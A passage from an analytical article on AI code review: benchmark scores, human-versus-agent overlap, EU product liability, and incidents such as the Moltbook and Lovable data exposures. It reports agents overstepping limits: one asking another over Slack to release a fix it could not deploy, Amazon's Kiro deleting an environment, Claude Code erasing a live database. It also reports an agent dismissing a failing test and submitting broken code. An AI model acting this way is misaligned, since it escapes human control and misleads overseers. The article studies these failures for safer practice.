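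The main score is the share of bugs the agent catches "within the top five comments", because developers have limited time to read comments. If the agent's second comment said that refunds would be wrong in a 31-day month, that would count as catching the bug, but it would not count if it were the sixth comment.

| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average |
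|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

The improvement from 47.7% to 71.9% took five months, from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Opus 5 in July. Stronger models have come out since. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

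### Could an agent replace the people?

Human reviewers caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs and missed the other 500. Opus 5 caught about 398 of the bugs they caught and 321 of the bugs they missed. Replacing the human reviewers with Opus 5 would therefore have lost about 102 catches and gained 321. Using both would have caught about 821 bugs.

The human score is 50% because the benchmark takes half its bugs from each source, so the score doesn't measure how good people are at review. But the agent can still be compared with people when the split is uneven. If people catch a fraction h of a project's known bugs, an agent with these scores catches 0.796h + 0.642(1 − h), which is more than h unless people catch over 76% of the bugs. On public projects like these, many teams that can have only one reviewer might do better with the agent.

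The agents did much worse on private code. When Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two very large repositories at one company, scores fell by up to 25.5%. A reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of those in the private ones. Most of the private bugs required knowledge of other files, of the company's systems or of how the program behaves when it runs. Yet this difference explained only a fifth of the gap in scores. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' later repairs in training, but could not have seen repairs to the private code.

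Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

Plausible text also misled the models. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did not do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it should, yet every model approved it. Spinellis describes a similar problem in people. A description that calls the refund "accurate to the day" could mislead both human and machine reviewers about a program that divides by 30.

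Agents also had more trouble with large changes and with changes meant to fix another bug. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that, for now, only narrow, low-stakes changes can skip human review, and that a person should make the final decision on anything consequential.

CRBugBench doesn't penalise false alarms, which can do more harm than wasting the reader's time. Even a sensible comment can lead to harm if another agent acts on it carelessly. In an example from Imbue (2026), a machine reviewer asked for more tests on a working change to some colour calculations. A weaker agent added the tests but also changed how the program rounded numbers. An existing test then failed, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated and submitted the broken code.

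### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic uses a team of agents to review nearly all its pull requests. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a review costs $15 to $25 on average, and the share of pull requests that get substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the agents caught a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

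Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, although engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it. The rise in comments doesn't show how many bugs the agents missed.

A more useful figure comes from *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, in which Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, reports that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at the claude.ai chat service. That is a substantial gain, because all of these bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, but about two thirds would still have got through.

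Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic worked this out. The review agents can consult records of past incidents, and if those records were available in the test, the agents might have recognised bugs they would have missed the first time. A fair test would remove the records, as Yang and colleagues removed each project's later history.

Anthropic sells an AI code reviewer, but it sorts its own code by risk and still requires people to approve each change in some code bases. A human review step has stopped at least one unexpected action by an agent. After a model upgrade, the agent, which could diagnose incidents but not change code, asked another agent over Slack to release its fix.

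### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

If one agent misses too many bugs, a team can add another. Opus 5 missed 35.8% of the bugs that people had let through. If two reviewers each miss that share and their misses are independent, 12.8% of the bugs (0.358 × 0.358) get past both. If they miss exactly the same bugs, the second review catches nothing new and 35.8% still get through.

Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt Clinton's argument that review agents with separate, narrow jobs don't share biases and blind spots. In one trial, an agent combined reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Individually, these models missed 51% to 53% of the bugs found after the code was merged. If their misses had been independent, only about 14% of the bugs would have got past all three, but the combined review missed 47.2%. The combining agent may have dropped some correct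 comments or ranked them too low, so the true overlap could be smaller. Still, combining three reviews by Sol alone did slightly better, missing 46.4%, so using different developers' models brought no visible benefit.

People and models seem to overlap less in the bugs they miss. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, so the bugs people missed were also harder for the model. The benchmark contains equal numbers of both kinds, and 17.9% of all its bugs got past both people and Opus 5. That is fairly close to the 14% expected if their misses were independent, and well below the 28.1% that Opus 5 missed on its own. A team that already uses a good machine reviewer may therefore gain more from adding a person than another model, provided the person looks at the code before reading the machine's comments.

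### Bugs nobody has found

All of these rates cover only known bugs, because CRBugBench includes only bugs that someone noticed and fixed. It can't count the bugs that both people and machines keep missing, which matter most to a team thinking of leaving its code unread.

Suppose a project has 100 known bugs, and an agent catches 72 of them. If the project also has 50 undiscovered bugs, and the agent would catch only ten of those, its true rate is 82 out of 150, or about 55%. The benchmark score would still be 72%, and the agent would get no credit for the ten new bugs, because each task counts only its one known bug.

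Planting defects avoids this problem, because the researchers know how many there are. Anthropic already tests new review agents by trying to slip malicious changes past them. A company could plant ordinary mistakes in the same way and count how many its people and its agents miss, separately and together. Some should be mistakes that only someone who knows the business would recognise, such as a refund rule that contradicts the customer's contract. Otherwise the test would favour agents, which do best when the bug is visible in the code.

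### What would settle whether people can stop reviewing

A company could let its tests and machine reviewers decide which changes to approve, then have people who know the code review a random sample of the approved changes before release, without seeing the machine's comments. Any serious defects they find would have been missed without human review. Anthropic has people check a sample of its automated approvals, weighted toward riskier ones, but Clinton doesn't say what they have found.

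This wouldn't show how engineers would behave if they knew that nobody would read their changes. Adams and colleagues note that engineers keep their standards higher when they expect coworkers to examine a change. People who direct agents may likewise write more careful requests if they expect someone to read the result.

Measuring that would take a randomised trial. The company would choose at random which changes a person would review, and tell authors in advance whether theirs would be reviewed. Changes in both groups would go through the same tests and machine review, then the same blind examination and long follow-up as in a trial comparing agents with programmers. The company would have to report the results separately for low-risk and high-risk code, and repeat at least part of the trial after replacing the model that writes or reviews the code.

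The size of the trial depends on how much extra risk the company can accept. Suppose 1% of changes have a serious defect whether or not a person reviews them. The company would need about 4,900 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that dropping human review raises that rate by no more than half a percentage point. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough changes quickly, although examining them all would take much longer. For a medical pump, half a percentage point is far too much. A margin ten times smaller would require 100 times as many changes, or about 490,000 in each group, far more than a pump maker is ever likely to write.

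## What happened when defects reached users

Until a company runs such a trial, much of the evidence about generated code in real use comes from individual failures. These cases show where each fault was and which check would have caught it, but not how often generated code fails, because people rarely write reports about programs that worked. In several of the best-known cases, the fault was outside the code.

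### A constant without a value

A Python script in Intel's librealsense, a software library for depth cameras, pauses for a few seconds while a camera starts up. Copilot replaced the number of seconds with a named constant, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC, which is normally good practice because the name explains what the number is for. But Copilot never gave the constant a value. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the script could start normally and then stop with an error.

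Liu and colleagues, who found the fault in their study of AI commits, report that it stayed in the project for more than three weeks before a maintainer set the constant to 3. Pylint, a free static analysis tool, would have reported the undefined name within seconds, and running the script once with a camera attached would also have shown the error.

The script is probably part of the project's own tests and measures how many frames per second a camera delivers, judging by its name, test-fps-performance.py, and the maintainer's note about a weekly run. If so, the fault probably never reached a customer. It probably just broke the test, so a real drop in camera performance could have gone unnoticed for those three weeks.

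### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, comment and vote while their human owners watch. It became popular within days in early 2026. Its founder announced, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said that AI had built the site from his idea of its architecture.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Supabase gives each site a public key, which every visitor's browser uses to request data. This is safe as long as the database has row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule might let only an agent's owner read its private messages. Moltbook had no working rules, so anyone with the public key could access the whole database.

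Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the cloud security firm found the fault by browsing the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes they had the key, and they used it to request the names and secret tokens of three agents. The database returned them, although a properly configured one would have returned nothing or an error. The researchers could have obtained 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. They could also read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts. They could rewrite anyone's posts too, which is dangerous because agents on the site read the posts and may follow instructions hidden in them.

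Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. The site closed the most sensitive tables at 23:29, but Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts. After that, it found another open table, with 29,631 more email addresses. The site made the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Wiz doesn't say how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had copied the data. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so others could have found it too.

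Reading the code might not have prevented this, because the key is meant to be public and the fault was that nobody had written the access rules. Someone who didn't know Supabase well enough to ask for those rules could have read every line of the page and found nothing wrong. A better check was a scenario in which a stranger uses the public key to request somebody else's messages. That supports testing behaviour instead of reading code, but only if the testers think to include the stranger, since scenarios in which agents post and reply would all have passed.

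Moltbook could close its database within hours, but it couldn't take back any email addresses that somebody had already copied. If teams read only the code whose failures are hard to undo, access rules should be among the first things they read.

### Missing access rules at Lovable

Others had made the same mistake before Moltbook. Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training create websites and apps by describing them, and many of these also store their data in Supabase. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes what happened when two employees of Replit, a competitor, examined some of these sites.

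On 20 March 2025 Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned people's LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Palmer altered a request that the page sent to its database and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to test 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase for the same flaw. It found the flaw in 170 of them, or 10.3%, exposing phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script tried only home pages and never logged in, so it probably missed some vulnerable projects. The showcase also isn't a random sample, so the rate among all Lovable apps could be higher or lower.

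Palmer notified Lovable on 21 March and published the findings 69 days later. In the meantime, another engineer took 47 minutes to find people's debts and home addresses on several Lovable sites, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025).

Lovable added a security scan in April. Palmer found that it checked only whether a database had an access rule, not whether the rule was correct. A rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the rules seemed to work for visitors who had logged in, but a request sent without a login bypassed them. Palmer could also add a record marked "paid" without paying.

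The two sides also disagreed about who was at fault. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. But Albergotti reports that in April Lovable had told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human security review for sensitive data. Many customers use Lovable because they can't program, and few of them could have carried out such a review.

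A later Lovable app, a teaching tool, had its access check the wrong way round, so it let strangers in and kept out users who had logged in. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Someone reading the code could have seen the fault, and logging in once as an ordinary user should also have revealed it.

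Apps can also leak data when their code is correct. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive replied that anyone can naturally open a public app, and Base44 said the owners of two of the named apps had meant them to be public. Where an owner hadn't meant an app to be public, checking the privacy setting could have prevented the leak.

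### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, customers in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to radio station WIXX's summary of the report.

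Amazon calls this user error. It says a misconfigured role, the setting that determines what a person or tool may do, caused the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also says no customers contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

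The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step and a badly set permission can let it through. Neither describes a latent defect in generated code, and reading Cost Explorer's code wouldn't have helped. The missing check was a limit on what the agent could do, or a requirement that a person approve the deletion.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes engineer Alexey Grigorev's similar experience with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated a live website as safe to delete and erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. Failures like this are usually obvious at once, but a latent defect such as the 30-day refund can go unnoticed for months, so the two kinds of failure need different safeguards.

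Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. In another, on 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times and reportedly lost 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

An internal Amazon document for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the mention of GenAI before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes this account to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document. CNBC reported that the executive in charge had also written that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established.

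Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Part of the disagreement may come from the wording. A change that an engineer types after taking a model's advice is AI-assisted, but the model didn't write it. The document also covered several months, while Amazon's reply concerned a few recent outages. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or that somebody had found that the first draft was wrong. Amazon sells coding agents and has reason to protect their reputation, but it also has the engineering records, which the newspapers lack. The public evidence doesn't establish that unread generated code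 caused these outages.

Accounts of what Amazon changed also conflict. The Safety Mag describes 90 days of extra approvals and documentation for work on critical systems, while Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both could be true if the approvals applied to everyone who worked on those systems.

OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists Amazon's cloud services among those affected. Amazon denies both points. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher who counted such entries to measure the harm from unread code would count this disputed claim as a fact.

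### The outages of November 2026

The response to a cluster of failures in November 2026 shows how readily people now suspect AI. Within about a week, problems hit Microsoft's email and office tools, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded aircraft for hours. By 18 November, Mathis (2026) was asking, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

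*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that the US government said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or the work of attackers. Nobody has produced evidence that generated code caused the outages, though this doesn't show that people wrote all the code involved.

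AI may have contributed in another way. AI tools are finding more security flaws, so organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. A rushed fix can break something else. If that happened here, the missing check was a test of the patch before release, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Surveys have the same problem with attribution. In one by Undo, which sells debugging tools, 81% of 300 engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The respondents decided what "linked" meant. Suppose half of a company's changes involve AI and are no riskier than the rest. If three changes cause incidents in six months, the chance that at least one of them involved AI is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. So a figure of 81% could arise even if AI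 added no risk per change.

### Who is responsible for code that nobody read

When a defect harms somebody, a court may have to decide who pays. Stanford Law School's critique of StrongDM's factory argues that existing legal frameworks rest on the assumption that someone looked at the work. It raises the question of who is responsible if an access management system fails because of an error no person saw: the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

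According to the critique, contracts have a similar gap. Software companies still use the disclaimers they used when engineers read every line, even for products whose code nobody has read. A seller could instead offer a warranty based on how many scenarios the product had passed, but insurers have no category for that risk, and no industry standard sets a passing score.

Two recent European acts apply to software regardless of how its maker produced the code. The critique doesn't discuss European law, and its claim that no regulatory framework addresses this way of making software is too strong.

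The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The maker is therefore just as liable for a defect if nobody read the code as if its staff read every line and missed it.

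Unread code could still weaken a maker's position in court. Under the directive, a maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A maker that never looked therefore can't rely on its own ignorance, and the defence is unlikely to cover a fault that a competent reader or a common tool would have found. Judges can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Contract terms can't exclude liability to the injured person, so the old disclaimers give much less protection against such claims.

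The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A patient harmed by a faulty medical pump could claim, but a customer who received ten cents too little would have to rely on the contract or consumer law, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The exposure of an email address wouldn't be enough for a claim either. It falls under data protection law, which requires appropriate security and has its own rules on compensation.

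The directive is also relevant to Lovable's claim that security is the customer's job. Under it, a manufacturer can be someone who has a product made and sells it under their own name, so a person who sold an app built with Lovable would probably count. The directive makes manufacturers of defective components liable in some cases too, but it is less clear whether that would include a company whose model generated the app.

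The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to address security before anyone is harmed. They must assess the risks, prevent unauthorised access, choose secure default settings, and regularly carry out effective security tests and reviews. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't require a person to read the code. A team that works as StrongDM did could probably comply if its tests were good enough and it documented them, though it would have to convince a regulator that machine reviews are effective.

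The act doesn't cover an ordinary website unless the site is part of how another product works, so Moltbook would probably fall outside it. The act also excludes medical devices, which have separate rules.

### What an incident report would need to record

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports should improve the record of what went wrong. But makers don't have to say whether a model wrote the faulty code or whether anyone had read it, so the reports can't show whether reading the code would have prevented the failure.

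To show that, a report would need at least:

- whether the fault was in code, a setting, a permission or advice that somebody followed
- who or what wrote the faulty part, with the request or specification behind it
- who read it before release, and roughly how long they spent
- which automatic checks ran on it, and their results
- the dates when the fault entered the product, first did harm and came to light

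Public accounts of the cases above leave much of this blank.

| Case | Where the fault was | Did anyone read that part before release? | Could a reader have seen the fault in the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| librealsense | Code | Not reported | Yes |
| Moltbook | Database rules | Not reported | Only by asking for the rules |
| Lovable showcase, 2025 | Database rules | Not reported | Only by asking for the rules |
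| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Permissions | Not reported | No |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Disputed | Not reported | Unknown |

Companies would also have to count the changes that caused no trouble, because incident counts alone can overstate the case for reading. Suppose a company made 12,000 changes in a year and nobody read 9,000 of them. If 30 of its 40 incidents came from unread changes, one change in 300 caused an incident among both the read and the unread changes. Reading might still have helped, because people tend to read the riskier changes, which would otherwise have failed more often. The company would therefore have to record, before release, how risky it judged each change to be.

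Investigators could test whether a reader would have noticed the fault behind a single incident. They would mix the faulty change, as it was before release, with similar changes that were sound, and give the set to ten reviewers who know the system but haven't heard about the incident, because almost any fault looks obvious afterwards. If six of the ten pointed out the fault, the best estimate would be that one careful reading had a 60% chance of preventing the failure. With so few reviewers, the true chance could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so investigators would need to combine the results of many incidents.

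They would also have to decide what to show the reviewers. In a case like Moltbook's, one group could receive only the site's code and another both the code and the database settings. If only the second group found the fault, the remedy would be to include the settings in every review, because more time on the code alone would not have helped.
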